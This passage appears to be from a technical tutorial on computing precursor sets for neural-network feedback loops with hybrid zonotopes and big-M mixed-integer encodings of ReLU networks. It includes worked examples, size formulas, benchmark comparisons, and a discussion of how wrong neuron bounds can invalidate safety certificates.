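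The generalised intersection matters most for precursor sets, because it can restrict some coordinates of a set while keeping the others. Suppose Z holds pairs of position and velocity, and Y is an interval of permitted velocities. With R = [0, 1], the operation keeps the pairs whose velocity lies in Y. The result includes the factors and equations of both sets, plus one equation for each matched coordinate, which here sets the velocity from Z equal to the number from Y. An interval has one generator and no equations, so the result has one more generator and one more equation than Z. We could also impose the lower and upper limits as two half-spaces, but that would add two generators and two equations.

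Intersecting a hybrid zonotope with a half-space works like the cut through the parallelogram, except that the range of the new factor must also account for the binary generators. The formula adds a generator and an equation even when they are redundant because the half-space already contains the whole set.

None of these operations needs an optimisation solver or a list of the pieces. In a generalised intersection, the numbers of binary generators add, while the numbers of possible pieces multiply. For example, if Z has 3 binary generators and 8 pieces, and Y has 2 binary generators and 4 pieces, their intersection has 5 binary generators and up to 32 pieces, because any piece of Z may meet any piece of Y.

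### Questions about the set

The work comes when somebody asks what the set contains. To find out whether Z is empty, a solver has to look for factors that satisfy

Aᶜξᶜ + Aᵇξᵇ = b

with every continuous factor in [−1, 1] and every binary factor equal to −1 or 1. This is a MILP without an objective. Z is empty exactly when no solution exists. To test whether Z contains a particular point z, we add the equation z = Gᶜξᶜ + Gᵇξᵇ + c. For a constrained zonotope, both questions are ordinary linear programs.

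The point 0.8 is not in the one-neuron set, because neither value of ξᵇ works. With ξᵇ = 1, the formula for x requires ξ₁ = −3.4, which is out of range. With ξᵇ = −1, it requires ξ₁ = 0.6, which is allowed, but the constraint then requires ξ₂ = −1.6, which is also out of range. A solver that started from the convex relaxation would find a solution, since 0.8 lies in [0, 3], and would then have to try the two values of ξᵇ separately.

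The safety check for a loop needs only the emptiness test, applied to the intersection of the precursor set and the starting set. Finding the largest value of a quantity over the set, such as the highest speed, is also a single MILP, with an objective added. Testing emptiness is often quicker, according to *Hybrid zonotopes*.

Proving that every start reaches a goal is harder, because the starting set must lie entirely inside the precursor set. Bird's thesis tests this by constructing the complement, the region outside the precursor set, and checking that the starting set does not intersect it. The complement of one constrained zonotope needs two binary generators for every continuous generator of the original. For a hybrid zonotope, the construction must find the non-empty pieces and intersect their complements. Even the one-neuron set, with two pieces and two continuous generators, goes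 from one binary generator to eight. For sets with thousands of pieces, this construction loses most of the benefit of storing a set without listing its pieces.

### Compared with a list of polytopes

The obvious alternative to a hybrid zonotope is to store each piece as its own constrained zonotope. *Hybrid zonotopes* compares the two methods on buildings whose heaters switch on below 22 °C and off above 24 °C. Both methods computed the exact set of temperatures and heater states that a building could reach after 100 time steps. The hybrid zonotope sizes are from before any redundant parts were removed.

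| Building | List: pieces | List: generators / equations | Hybrid zonotope: (n_g, n_b, n_c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 rooms, 1 heater | 17 | 1,833 / 82 | (1,003, 300, 900) |
| 6 rooms, 2 heaters | 285 | 32,807 / 2,597 | (1,906, 600, 1,800) |
| 9 rooms, 3 heaters | 13,590 | 1,710,990 / 229,680 | (2,809, 900, 2,700) |
| 12 rooms, 4 heaters | Unfinished after 20 hours | – | (3,712, 1,200, 3,600) |

The list is usable for the smallest building, where an emptiness test means solving at most 17 linear programs, whereas the hybrid zonotope requires a MILP with 300 binary variables. For nine rooms, the same test on the list can take 13,590 linear programs, and the list has about 600 times as many generators as the hybrid zonotope. The list therefore suits systems that switch rarely but becomes impractical when many switches can combine.

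The hybrid zonotope for nine rooms has 66,523 non-empty pieces, almost five times as many as the list. The MLD model splits the set at every temperature threshold, while the list method splits it only where a heater changes state. The extra pieces don't make the set less accurate, but a solver may have to search through them.

The comparison included a third method, which writes out the MLD constraints for all 100 steps as one large MILP. For nine rooms, the MILP had 1,009 continuous variables, 1,203 binary variables and 6,545 inequalities, and its size also grew only linearly with the number of steps. The compactness therefore comes from keeping the binary variables, which does not require a zonotope. The hybrid zonotope has the added benefit that its result is a set in the same form, so further intersections and linear maps can be applied to it.

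## How is the precursor set of a mixed logical dynamical system computed?

An MLD model consists of linear equations and linear inequalities, both of which can be applied to hybrid zonotopes without approximation. The precursor set can therefore be computed with a short sequence of matrix operations. These operations build a set that pairs every current state with its possible next states, keep the pairs whose next state lies in the target, and extract the current states from those pairs. Bird and colleagues worked out most of these steps for the forward direction, which is the easier place to start.

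### The forward formula

In compact form, an MLD model has the update x⁺ = Ax + B_u u + B_w w + B_aff and the inequalities E_x x + E_u u + E_w w ≤ E_aff. Suppose the state lies in a set R, the input in U and the auxiliary variables in W, all written as hybrid zonotopes. Without the inequalities, we could map each set through its matrix and add the results. But the inequalities restrict which combinations of x, u and w may occur, and we can't tell from x⁺ alone which combination produced it. With u = 0, the standard example has the update x⁺ = 1.6z − 0.8x. Combining x = 5 with z = 0 would give x⁺ = −4, which the real system never reaches from 5.

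The main theorem of *Hybrid zonotopes* solves this by carrying the left-hand sides of the inequalities along as extra coordinates:

s = E_x x + E_u u + E_w w

The calculation then has three steps.

1. Stack x⁺ and s into one vector. Both are affine in x, u and w, so before the inequalities apply, the possible vectors form the hybrid zonotope [A; E_x]R ⊕ [B_u; E_u]U ⊕ [B_w; E_w]W ⊕ [B_aff; 0]. Here ⊕ is the Minkowski sum, and a semicolon places one matrix on top of another.
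2. Keep only the vectors with s ≤ E_aff. This takes one half-space cut for each inequality.
3. Project onto x⁺, which drops s.

The result is exactly the set of successors. Any permitted x, u and w produce a vector that remains after the cuts, and every remaining vector came from some x, u and w that satisfy the inequalities.

Let the model have n_r real auxiliary variables, n_δ binary ones and n_e inequalities. W is then a box with n_r continuous generators, n_δ binary generators and no equations, and each half-space cut adds one continuous generator and one equation. After k steps from a starting set R₀, the size is

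n_g(k) = n_g(0) + k(n_g,U + n_r + n_e)

n_b(k) = n_b(0) + k(n_b,U + n_δ)

n_c(k) = n_c(0) + k(n_c,U + n_e)

where n_g,U, n_b,U and n_c,U give the size of the input set. These formulas account for the sizes of the heated buildings. With six rooms and two heaters, the model has six binary auxiliary variables, no real ones and 18 inequalities, and the outside temperature is an input with one generator. Each step therefore adds 19 continuous generators, 6 binary generators and 18 equations. A starting box with six generators grows to (1,906, 600, 1,800) in 100 steps.

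The formula is exact only while R stays inside the domain X for which the modeller chose the big-M constants. States outside X have no successor in the model, so the computation omits them without warning. In the standard example with u = 0, the starting set [8, 12] gives [6.4, 8] instead of [6.4, 9.6]. Over several steps, the final set may be too small unless every set in the sequence lies inside X. Bird and colleagues suggest checking this by intersecting each set with the complement of X.

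### The state-update set

Running this calculation backwards is impossible, because the last projection leaves only x⁺ and discards the state it came from. Siefert, Bird and colleagues kept that state in their 2022 letter on robust successor and precursor sets, which Bird's thesis *Hybrid zonotopes* reprints with minor changes. They defined the state-update set, which holds every possible transition over the domain:

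Φ = { (x, x⁺) : x ∈ X and x⁺ = f(x, u) for some u ∈ U }

For a system with n state variables, Φ has 2n dimensions, so we can draw it when n = 1. The system x⁺ = 0.8|x| on [−10, 10] has a V-shaped state-update set with ends at (−10, 8) and (10, 8) and its tip at (0, 0). To find the precursor set of [0.4, 0.8], we keep the parts of the V between heights 0.4 and 0.8 and read off their x-values. There is one part on each arm, so the precursor set is [−1, −0.5] ∪ [0.5, 1]. To find a successor set, we keep the part of the V above a starting interval and read off its heights.

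To build Φ for an MLD system, we repeat the forward calculation with the whole domain X as the starting set and with x as an additional block of coordinates:

[I; A; E_x]X ⊕ [0; B_u; E_u]U ⊕ [0; B_w; E_w]W ⊕ [0; B_aff; 0]

The rest is as before, except that the final projection keeps both x and x⁺. The factors of X appear in all three blocks, so each next state stays paired with the current state that led to it.

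Since the extra block adds no factors, the size of Φ follows from the same count:

n_g,Φ = n_g,X + n_g,U + n_r + n_e

n_b,Φ = n_b,X + n_b,U + n_δ

n_c,Φ = n_c,X + n_c,U + n_e

For the six-room building, the domain has six continuous generators for the temperatures and two binary generators for the heaters. With the outside temperature held constant, the formulas give (24, 8, 18), matching the size reported in Bird's thesis.

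We apply the successor rule only once, to build the state-update set Φ. Every later step, forward or backward, only combines Φ with another set, and the computing time per step grows in proportion to n. We can also simplify Φ before reusing it. However, each forward step adds slightly more to the description than the direct formula does, because it also includes the factors of the domain and n equations that match them to the current set.

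### The precursor identity

Let T be the target. The precursor set is

Pre(T) = [I 0](Φ ∩_[0 I] T)

The generalised intersection keeps the pairs in Φ whose second half lies in T, and the matrix [I 0] then projects those pairs onto their first half. We prove the identity by showing that each side contains the other.

Any x in the set on the right is the first element of some pair (x, x⁺) in Φ with x⁺ in T. By the definition of Φ, x lies in X and x⁺ = f(x, u) for some allowed input u. This input takes x into T, so x belongs to Pre(T).

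If x is in Pre(T), then x is in X and f(x, u) is in T for some allowed u. The pair (x, f(x, u)) is in Φ by definition, and it is in the intersection because its second component is in T. Projecting the pair gives x, so x belongs to the set on the right.

For an MLD system, the proof requires the hybrid zonotope built above to contain exactly the real system's transitions. With ε = 0, it does if the updates agree at every switching threshold. With a positive ε, the states in the gap are missing from Φ and from every precursor set computed with it.

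Bird's thesis adds the condition that every state in the target must be reachable from somewhere in the domain, but the proof doesn't use it. A target state that can't be reached from X contributes no pairs to the intersection and no states to Pre(T). For example, if x⁺ = 0.8|x|, the target [−0.4, 0.8] contains negative values that the system never reaches, and the identity still gives the correct answer, [−1, 1]. An engineer can therefore specify an unsafe region without first checking which parts of it the system can reach.

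### The size of the result

By the size rules for generalised intersections and linear maps, the precursor set has the size

n_g = n_g,T + n_g,Φ

n_b = n_b,T + n_b,Φ

n_c = n_c,T + n_c,Φ + n

Substituting the size of Φ shows that each real auxiliary variable adds one continuous generator and each binary one adds one binary generator. Each inequality adds one continuous generator and one equation. Inequalities usually account for most of the size because there are so many.

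The system x⁺ = 0.8|x| is the standard example with u fixed at 0, so it has the same auxiliary variables, δ and z, and the same six inequalities. The count for the target [0.4, 0.8] follows.

| Part | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain [−10, 10] | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Auxiliary variable z | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Auxiliary variable δ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Six inequalities | 6 | 0 | 6 |
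| **State-update set** | **8** | **1** | **6** |
| Target [0.4, 0.8] | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matching x⁺ to the target | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Precursor set** | **9** | **1** | **7** |

Written out, the variables are x = 10ξ₁, z = 10ξ₂ and δ = 0.5 + 0.5ξᵇ. Each inequality becomes an equation with its own extra factor. For instance, z ≤ 10δ becomes

10ξ₂ + 10ξ₅ − 5ξᵇ = −5

where ξ₅ = −1 means that z equals 10δ, and larger values of ξ₅ mean that z is further below it. The target is 0.6 + 0.2ξ₉, and the next state is 1.6z − 0.8x, so the equation that matches them is

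−8ξ₁ + 16ξ₂ = 0.6 + 0.2ξ₉

If ξᵇ = 1, the six inequalities require x ≥ 0 and z = x. The matching equation then becomes 0.8x = 0.6 + 0.2ξ₉, so x ranges from 0.5 to 1. If ξᵇ = −1, the inequalities require x ≤ 0 and z = 0. The equation then becomes −0.8x = 0.6 + 0.2ξ₉, so x ranges from −1 to −0.5.

The introduction to binary factors described the same two intervals as x = 0.25ξᶜ + 0.75ξᵇ, which has one continuous generator, one binary generator and no equations. The identity uses eight more continuous generators and seven more equations than the set requires. Its one binary generator is necessary because the two intervals are separate. The identity is larger because it describes how the model computes a next state anywhere in [−10, 10], including the intermediate product z, while the short formula describes only the two intervals.

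### Free inputs and fixed controllers

Pre(T) leaves the input free. In the standard example with inputs in [−1, 1], the precursor set of [0.4, 0.8] is the interval [−2.25, 2.25]. To get the smaller set P(T) for a fixed controller, we need a state-update set that contains only the transitions that controller produces.

We can build the closed-loop state-update set by writing the controller's logic into the MLD model. Siefert and colleagues instead keep the input u as a coordinate and build a larger set of triples (x, u, x⁺). They describe the controller separately by its graph set, which contains every pair (x, π(x)) over the domain. Intersecting the two sets keeps only the triples in which u = π(x), and projecting out u gives the closed-loop state-update set. With n states and m inputs, the intersection increases the size of the representation by the size of the graph set plus n + m equations.

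With this separation, a new controller doesn't require a new model of the plant. Each part can also use the construction that suits it best. Siefert and colleagues use the separation with nonlinear plants, and Zhang and colleagues give a closed formula for linear plants with ReLU networks.

### Several steps back

To go back another step, we use the precursor set as the new target. Φ stays the same, so every step adds the same amount. After t steps, the size is

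(n_g,T + t·n_g,Φ, n_b,T + t·n_b,Φ, n_c,T + t·(n_c,Φ + n))

*pyspect* (2025), a toolbox for checking temporal-logic specifications, obtains its multi-step backward sets by this kind of repetition.

For x⁺ = 0.8|x|, the description of the set t steps back has size (1 + 8t, t, 7t). Two steps back, the set is [−1.25, −0.625] together with [0.625, 1.25]. Ten steps back, it is still two intervals, but the description has grown to (81, 10, 70). The ten binary factors allow 1,024 combinations, and only two of them give a non-empty piece. The first factor gives the sign of the starting state, and the others are fixed because every later state is positive. Adding one binary factor per step is efficient when the number of pieces multiplies, but it makes the description needlessly large when, as here, the number doesn't.

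The switches in the heated building can combine in many ways. Bird's thesis starts from the set of temperatures and heater states that the six-room building could reach after 50 steps, which has size (68, 13, 62), and computes 50 steps backwards from it. The growth formula gives (1,268, 413, 1,362), which matches the reported size of the result. The computation took 0.34 seconds. A method that stores the same set as a list of convex pieces took 202 seconds and produced 1,125 constrained zonotopes, with 147,637 generators and 28,387 equations in total. These times cover only the construction. Testing whether the hybrid zonotope is empty still requires solving a MILP with 413 binary variables.

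Each step keeps only states in the domain X, so the t-step set contains the states from which the system can reach T in t steps without leaving X. This is useful if the system must not leave X. In a safety proof, however, the set can omit states from which the system leaves X and later enters the unsafe region. The analyst therefore has to show separately that runs stay in X, as they do in the standard example.

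### Disturbances

Suppose an unknown disturbance v from a set V is added to the next state, so that x⁺ = f(x, u) + v. The robust precursor set contains the states from which the system reaches the target whatever the disturbance turns out to be:

Pre(T, V) = { x ∈ X : some u ∈ U gives f(x, u) + v ∈ T for every v ∈ V }

The controller chooses u before it knows v, so a single input has to work for every disturbance. To compute the set, we shrink the target first. The Minkowski difference, also known as the Pontryagin difference, is

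T ⊖ V = { y : y + v ∈ T for every v ∈ V }

The condition in the robust precursor set then requires f(x, u) to lie in T ⊖ V, so Pre(T, V) = Pre(T ⊖ V), and the identity above applies to the smaller target. For x⁺ = 0.8|x| with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, the target [0.4, 0.8] shrinks to [0.5, 0.7], and the robust precursor set is [−0.875, −0.625] together with [0.625, 0.875]. If the error can exceed 0.2, the shrunken target is empty, and no starting state is guaranteed to reach the original target.

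For a fixed controller, this is the must-reach set. Safety proofs need the may-reach set, which we get by enlarging the target to T ⊕ (−V) instead. In the example, the enlarged target is [0.3, 0.9], and the may-reach set is [−1.125, −0.375] ∪ [0.375, 1.125]. If V is a zonotope, enlarging the target adds only V's generators and no binary generators or equations.

Forward analysis benefits in the same way, because it also adds disturbances through a Minkowski sum. In *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026), the reachable sets have the same number of binary variables with or without disturbances.

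Shrinking a target is far more expensive. Bird's thesis uses a recursion for a zonotope V with centre c_V and generators g₁, g₂ and so on. It starts with Z = T − c_V and, for each generator g in turn, replaces Z with

(Z + g) ∩ (Z − g)

Each intersection contains two copies of the previous description, so the numbers of factors and equations double with every generator of V. With n_g,V generators, the size after one step back is

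n_g = 2^n_g,V · n_g,T + n_g,Φ

n_b = 2^n_g,V · n_b,T + n_b,Φ

n_c = 2^n_g,V · (n_c,T + n) + n_c,Φ

Each step multiplies the size of the previous result, so the size grows exponentially with the number of steps. Koeln and colleagues likewise give a computational complexity for this operation that doubles with every generator. The thesis measured the growth on a system with two state variables that switches between two linear updates, with a parallelogram as the target and a disturbance of up to 0.05 in each coordinate.

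| Calculation | Size (n_g, n_b, n_c) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps back, no disturbance | (50, 3, 36) | 0.12 ms |
| 3 steps forward, with disturbance | (56, 3, 36) | 0.23 ms |
| 3 steps back, with disturbance | (464, 21, 378) | 2.92 ms |
| 6 steps back, with disturbance | (30,032, 1,365, 24,570) | 50 s |

Without the disturbance, six steps back would have given only (98, 6, 72). Removing redundant parts of Φ beforehand cut the time for six robust steps from 50 to 19 seconds, but did not remove any of the 1,365 binary generators.

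The recursion can also give the wrong answer when Z has gaps, although the thesis states that it works for any set. It tests only the two ends of each disturbance segment. If both ends are in a convex set, so are the points between them, but a set with gaps may not contain those points. With Z = [−1, −0.5] ∪ [0.5, 1], the precursor set computed earlier, and a disturbance between −0.75 and 0.75, the recursion returns [−0.25, 0.25]. From y = 0, the extreme disturbances lead to −0.75 and 0.75, which are both in Z, but a disturbance of 0 leaves the state in the gap. The true difference is empty because the disturbance range has length 1.5 and each interval of Z has length 0.5.

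The first step back from a convex target is therefore safe, but later steps usually start from a set with several pieces, for which the recursion can return too large a set. Such a set cannot support a claim that the system must reach its goal, because it may include states from which the system can miss it. This error cannot occur if the gaps between the pieces are wider than the disturbance segment, as they are in the example with an error of 0.1. For sets with narrower gaps, the exact result can be computed by taking the complement of the target, enlarging it by −V and taking the complement again, but complements of hybrid zonotopes also require a lot of computation.

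Under-approximating the difference would take less computation and would be conservative. *Projection-free computation of robust controllable sets with constrained zonotopes* (Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano, 2024) gives such an approximation in closed form, without increasing the size of the set's representation. The method is for linear systems and convex targets, so it could handle the first step back for a switching system but would need an extension for later steps.

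## How does the big-M encoding turn a ReLU network into such a system?

The precursor identity works on any MLD model. To use it on a neural feedback loop, we need linear inequalities that hold exactly when every neuron computes its ReLU. Four inequalities and one binary variable per neuron are enough, and the remaining work is mostly arranging matrices. The constants in the inequalities need more care because they must be valid bounds on each neuron's input.

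### One neuron

Let v be the input to a neuron and y = max(0, v) its output. Suppose v stays between l and u for every state in the domain, with l < 0 < u. These two numbers are the neuron's pre-activation bounds. With a binary variable δ, the encoding is

y ≥ 0

y ≥ v

y ≤ v − l(1 − δ)

y ≤ uδ

If δ = 0, the neuron is off. The first and last inequalities force y = 0, the second then requires v ≤ 0, and the third requires v ≥ l. If δ = 1, the neuron is on. The middle two inequalities force y = v, the first then requires v ≥ 0, and the last requires v ≤ u. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that, given valid bounds, y is the ReLU of v exactly when some δ satisfies the inequalities.

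At v = 0, both values of δ are feasible and give y = 0. The encoding therefore needs no tolerance ε, and, as in the standard example, the ambiguous δ at this one point does not affect a precursor set.

The general MLD rules produce six inequalities for the same neuron. Two tie δ to the sign of v, and with ε = 0 they are v ≥ l(1 − δ) and v ≤ uδ. The other four set y equal to δv. Their upper bounds on y already match the encoding, and their lower bounds are y ≥ lδ and y ≥ v − u(1 − δ). Because the output of a ReLU is never below 0 or v, we can tighten these lower bounds to y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v. The two sign conditions then become redundant, which leaves the four inequalities of the encoding. The first condition follows from 0 ≤ y ≤ v − l(1 − δ), and the second from v ≤ y ≤ uδ.

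### Where the encoding came from

Control engineers had the components of this encoding in 1999, but the ReLU version became common through work on verifying neural networks, much of it on image classifiers. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, used it to compute how far an input can change before a classifier's confidence in its answer drops too low. They wrote six inequalities per neuron, with a single constant M in place of −l and u. Two of the six are redundant, for the reason just given.

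A month later, Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, gave a version with four inequalities and a "sufficiently large" M, in which the binary variable is 1 when the neuron is off. They acknowledge that earlier work had informally encoded single neurons. They combined the constraints for all the layers and showed that a network can produce an output from a given input set exactly when the resulting mixed-integer program has a solution.

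One of their test cases was a controller that balances a pole on a cart, with three hidden layers of 16 ReLUs each. They searched, for instance, a small box of states where the pole leans to the right for any state in which the controller did not strongly prefer a push to the right. The solver found none. This result covers only single decisions. Their program contained the network but no equation for how the cart and pole move, so it could not show where a sequence of decisions leads.

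The form with separate l and u appears in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017). With a single constant, M has to be the larger of −l and u, so one side of the encoding is looser than it needs to be. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) describes this as fundamentally the same encoding with slightly worse bounds. However, when Tjeng and colleagues switched to a single constant for a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds. Nearly all of the extra time went into computing the bounds.

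The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) lists ten papers that use the big-M encoding. By then, researchers were also using the encoding in control again. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) combined it with a switching plant to prove stability.

### Assembling the closed loop

In a network, the input to each neuron is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs. Number the hidden layers from 1 to L, let y_k be the vector of outputs of layer k, and set y₀ = x. The inputs to layer k are then W_k y_{k−1} + b_k, and the control input is π(x) = W_out y_L + b_out. Substituting these expressions for v removes v from the encoding. For each layer, with all variables on the left, the inequalities become

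−y_k ≤ 0

W_k y_{k−1} − y_k ≤ −b_k

−W_k y_{k−1} + y_k − D(l_k)δ_k ≤ b_k − l_k

y_k − D(u_k)δ_k ≤ 0

Here l_k, u_k and δ_k have one entry per neuron, and D(·) places a vector on the diagonal of a matrix. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* states the encoding in this layer-by-layer form. If the bounds are valid, the encoding of each neuron is exact, so the encoding of the whole network is too.

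The plant contributes only the update rule:

x⁺ = Ax + BW_out y_L + Bb_out

This is an MLD model in compact form. Its auxiliary vector w contains every y_k and every δ_k, and the matrices are as follows.

| Part of the MLD model | Content for a linear plant with a ReLU network |
|---|---|
| A | The plant's own matrix A |
| B_u and E_u | Absent, because the network determines the input |
| B_w | BW_out in the columns of y_L, zeros elsewhere |
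| B_aff | Bb_out |
| E_x | W₁ and −W₁ in the rows of the first layer, zeros elsewhere |
| E_w | The coefficients of all y_k and δ_k |
| E_aff | The biases and lower bounds |

The state x appears only in the inequalities of the first layer. Each later layer uses the previous layer's outputs, so the nonzero entries of E_w lie in a chain of blocks.

A network with N hidden neurons therefore adds N real auxiliary variables, N binary variables and 4N inequalities. Applying the general MLD rules mechanically would give the same variables but 6N inequalities. For the cart's network of 15 neurons, the model has 15 real variables, 15 binary variables and 60 inequalities, compared with 90 inequalities under the general rules.

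The plant may also switch. If it already has an MLD model with an input u and its own auxiliary variables, we replace u by W_out y_L + b_out in both the update and the inequalities, then append the network's variables and inequalities to the plant's. For example, the textbook system that multiplies its state by 0.8 or −0.8 has one real auxiliary variable, one binary auxiliary variable and six inequalities. Adding a 15-neuron network as its controller would raise these counts to 16, 16 and 66. This method avoids working out how the plant's regions intersect the network's pieces, which for a large network would be the hardest part of writing the loop as a piecewise-affine system.

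### Control inputs with limits

Real actuators have limits. If a network asks for a push of 3 and the motor can deliver at most 1, the plant receives 1. This clipping is also piecewise affine, and Zhang and colleagues point out that two more ReLU layers can express it. For limits u_min and u_max, the clipped input is

sat(u) = ReLU(−ReLU(u_max − u) + u_max − u_min) + u_min

The inner ReLU outputs how far u is below the upper limit, or 0 if u is above it. Subtracting this output from u_max gives the smaller of u and u_max. The outer ReLU enforces the lower limit in the same way. With limits of −1 and 1, a request of 3 makes the inner ReLU 0 and the outer one 2, so the plant receives 2 − 1 = 1. A request of −4 makes the inner ReLU 5 and the outer one 0, so the plant receives −1. A request of 0.5 passes through unchanged.

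Clipping m control inputs adds 2m neurons, and therefore 2m real variables, 2m binary variables and 8m inequalities. The rest of the model stays the same, because the clipped controller is itself a ReLU network.

### How to find the bounds

Each neuron has its own bounds l and u. Finite bounds exist whenever the domain is a bounded polytope, and *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) uses this to prove that a ReLU network on such a domain always has an exact mixed-integer form. The hard part is finding valid bounds that are close to the true extremes.

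Interval propagation is the fastest way to compute the bounds. It starts from a box around the domain and moves forward one layer at a time. Each neuron's input is an affine function of the previous layer's outputs, so its bounds l and u follow from the ranges of those outputs. The neuron's output then lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u), and the next layer starts from those ranges.

Interval propagation gives exact bounds for the first layer if the domain is a box, since the entries of the state can then vary independently. In later layers, the bounds are usually loose. For example, suppose the state x lies in [−1, 1] and two first-layer neurons output ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which both range from 0 to 1. If a second-layer neuron receives their sum minus 1.5, interval propagation puts its input between −1.5 and 0.5. But the sum is |x|, which is at most 1, so the true range is −1.5 to −0.5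 and the neuron is always off. These errors build up from layer to layer, and according to *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024), the bounds weaken exponentially with depth.

Linear programming takes some of these dependencies into account. We write down the big-M inequalities of all earlier layers, let their binary variables take any value between 0 and 1, and solve two linear programs per neuron, one to maximise its input and one to minimise it. The relaxation only adds feasible points, so the resulting bounds are always valid. In the example, the relaxation limits the first output to at most (1 + x)/2 and the second to at most (1 − x)/2. Their sum is at most 1, and the linear program finds the exact upper bound of −0.5.

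If the binary variables stay binary, the same calculation gives the exact range of any neuron, but each bound then requires solving a MILP. Tjeng and colleagues note that the solver can stop early, because the best limit it has proved so far is a valid bound. Other methods need an intermediate amount of computation. CROWN carries a linear upper and lower bound on each neuron through the network instead of an interval. Another method solves small optimisation problems for one layer at a time, and Sosnin and Tsay report that its running time grows linearly with depth for networks of fixed width.

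The variables y and y − v are both non-negative, and one of them is always zero. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* mentions that when good big-M constants are hard to obtain, Gurobi can use its branching rule to keep one variable in such a pair at zero. This helps with a single optimisation problem but not with building a precursor set, because the set operations need the inequalities themselves.

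### Neurons that never switch

If u ≤ 0, the neuron is off throughout the domain and y = 0, so we can delete it. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and y = v, so we can substitute the affine expression for v into the next layer. In both cases the neuron needs no binary variable, real variable or inequalities. Only an unstable neuron, whose input can take either sign, needs the full encoding. For example, on the domain [−4, 1] the one-neuron loop x⁺ = x − 1.5·ReLU(x − 1) reduces to x⁺ = x, because the neuron never turns on.

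The counts N, N and 4N are therefore upper limits. Once the bounds are known, the number of unstable neurons replaces N. If the bounds also show that the network's output always stays within the actuator limits, the two extra layers that clip the output are always on and drop out of the model.

Tighter bounds can reveal more of these neurons, as the second-layer neuron in the example showed. Tjeng and colleagues therefore start with interval bounds, which take little computation, and solve linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undetermined. On average, about 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs in their digit classifier were unstable, compared with about 546 in a network with the same architecture but different training.

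Those numbers are probably too optimistic for precursor sets. Tjeng and colleagues allowed only small changes to a given image, which leaves most neurons little room to change sign. A state-update set has to cover the whole domain X, and more neurons can change sign over a larger domain. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the classifier's bounds over all valid images, the mean time per image rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, not counting the hour spent on the bounds themselves. However, the state-update set covers a single time step, and every further step backwards reuses it, so one set of bounds is enough. Sosnin and Tsay put several time steps into one program, so they have to propagate bounds through each copy of the network in turn.

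### The one-neuron loop as an MLD model

The loop x⁺ = x − 1.5·ReLU(x − 1) on the domain [−4, 4] shows the whole procedure. The input to the neuron is v = x − 1, which ranges from l = −5 to u = 3. With y for the neuron's output, the update is

x⁺ = x − 1.5y

and the encoding gives four inequalities:

| Inequality | With δ = 0 | With δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −y ≤ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 |
| x − y ≤ 1 | y ≥ x − 1 | y ≥ x − 1 |
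| −x + y + 5δ ≤ 4 | y ≤ x + 4 | y ≤ x − 1 |
| y − 3δ ≤ 0 | y ≤ 0 | y ≤ 3 |

With δ = 0, the inequalities reduce to y = 0 and −4 ≤ x ≤ 1. With δ = 1, they reduce to y = x − 1 and 1 ≤ x ≤ 4. Together, the two cases cover the domain and overlap only at x = 1, where both give y = 0.

These are the two cases from the earlier hand calculation, so for the target [0, 0.5] the MLD model gives the same two intervals, [0, 0.5] from δ = 0 and [2, 3] from δ = 1.

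### What a wrong constant does

If u is set to 1 instead of 3, the last inequality becomes y ≤ δ. The constraints for δ = 0 don't change. For δ = 1, y must still equal x − 1 but can't exceed 1, so x can be at most 2. At x = 2.5, δ = 0 fails because the neuron's input is positive, and δ = 1 fails because y would have to be 1.5. The model therefore has no next state for x = 2.5 or any other state above 2.

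The computed precursor set is now [0, 0.5] together with the single point 2. If [0, 0.5] is the unsafe region and the system starts in [2.2, 2.8], the check finds no overlap between the starting states and the precursor set, and wrongly certifies the loop as safe. The loop moves [2.2, 2.8] to [0.1, 0.4] in one step, so every starting state enters the unsafe region.

This happens because the four inequalities encode more than the ReLU. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) points out that they also encode the bounds l ≤ v ≤ u. These bounds exclude nothing if they hold on the whole domain, but otherwise the model excludes every state that violates them.

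In a deeper network, a wrong bound can remove states from the middle of the domain, where their absence may be harder to notice than at the edge. On [−1, 1], two first-layer neurons can supply a second-layer neuron with the input 1 − |x|, which is largest at x = 0. An upper bound of 0.5 on this input would remove the states between −0.5 and 0.5. If a wrong bound instead implies that a neuron never turns on, and the analyst removes the neuron, the model keeps all its states but maps some of them to the wrong next state. Without its neuron, the one-neuron loop would become x⁺ = x everywhere, and its precursor set would lose all of [2, 3].

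A constant that is too large is much less harmful. With l = −30 and u = 30, the one-neuron model still describes the loop exactly on [−4, 4], and only its convex relaxation gets worse. At v = 0, the relaxation allows y up to 15, compared with 1.875 for the correct bounds, so a solver may have to try more cases. It is therefore safer to round an uncertain bound outwards.

Bounds estimated from data need particular caution because the data may miss the extremes. *Model-Based Control with Sparse Neural Dynamics* (2023), which uses the encoding to plan actions with a learned model, obtains l and u by running a recorded dataset through the network. If the resulting bounds are too tight, the planner overlooks some options, which may be acceptable. In a safety proof, such bounds can cause the error described above. For example, sampling the one-neuron loop only at states up to 2 would give u = 1.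 Interval propagation and linear programming avoid the problem because their bounds hold for every state in the domain, provided that each layer starts from valid bounds on the layer before it.

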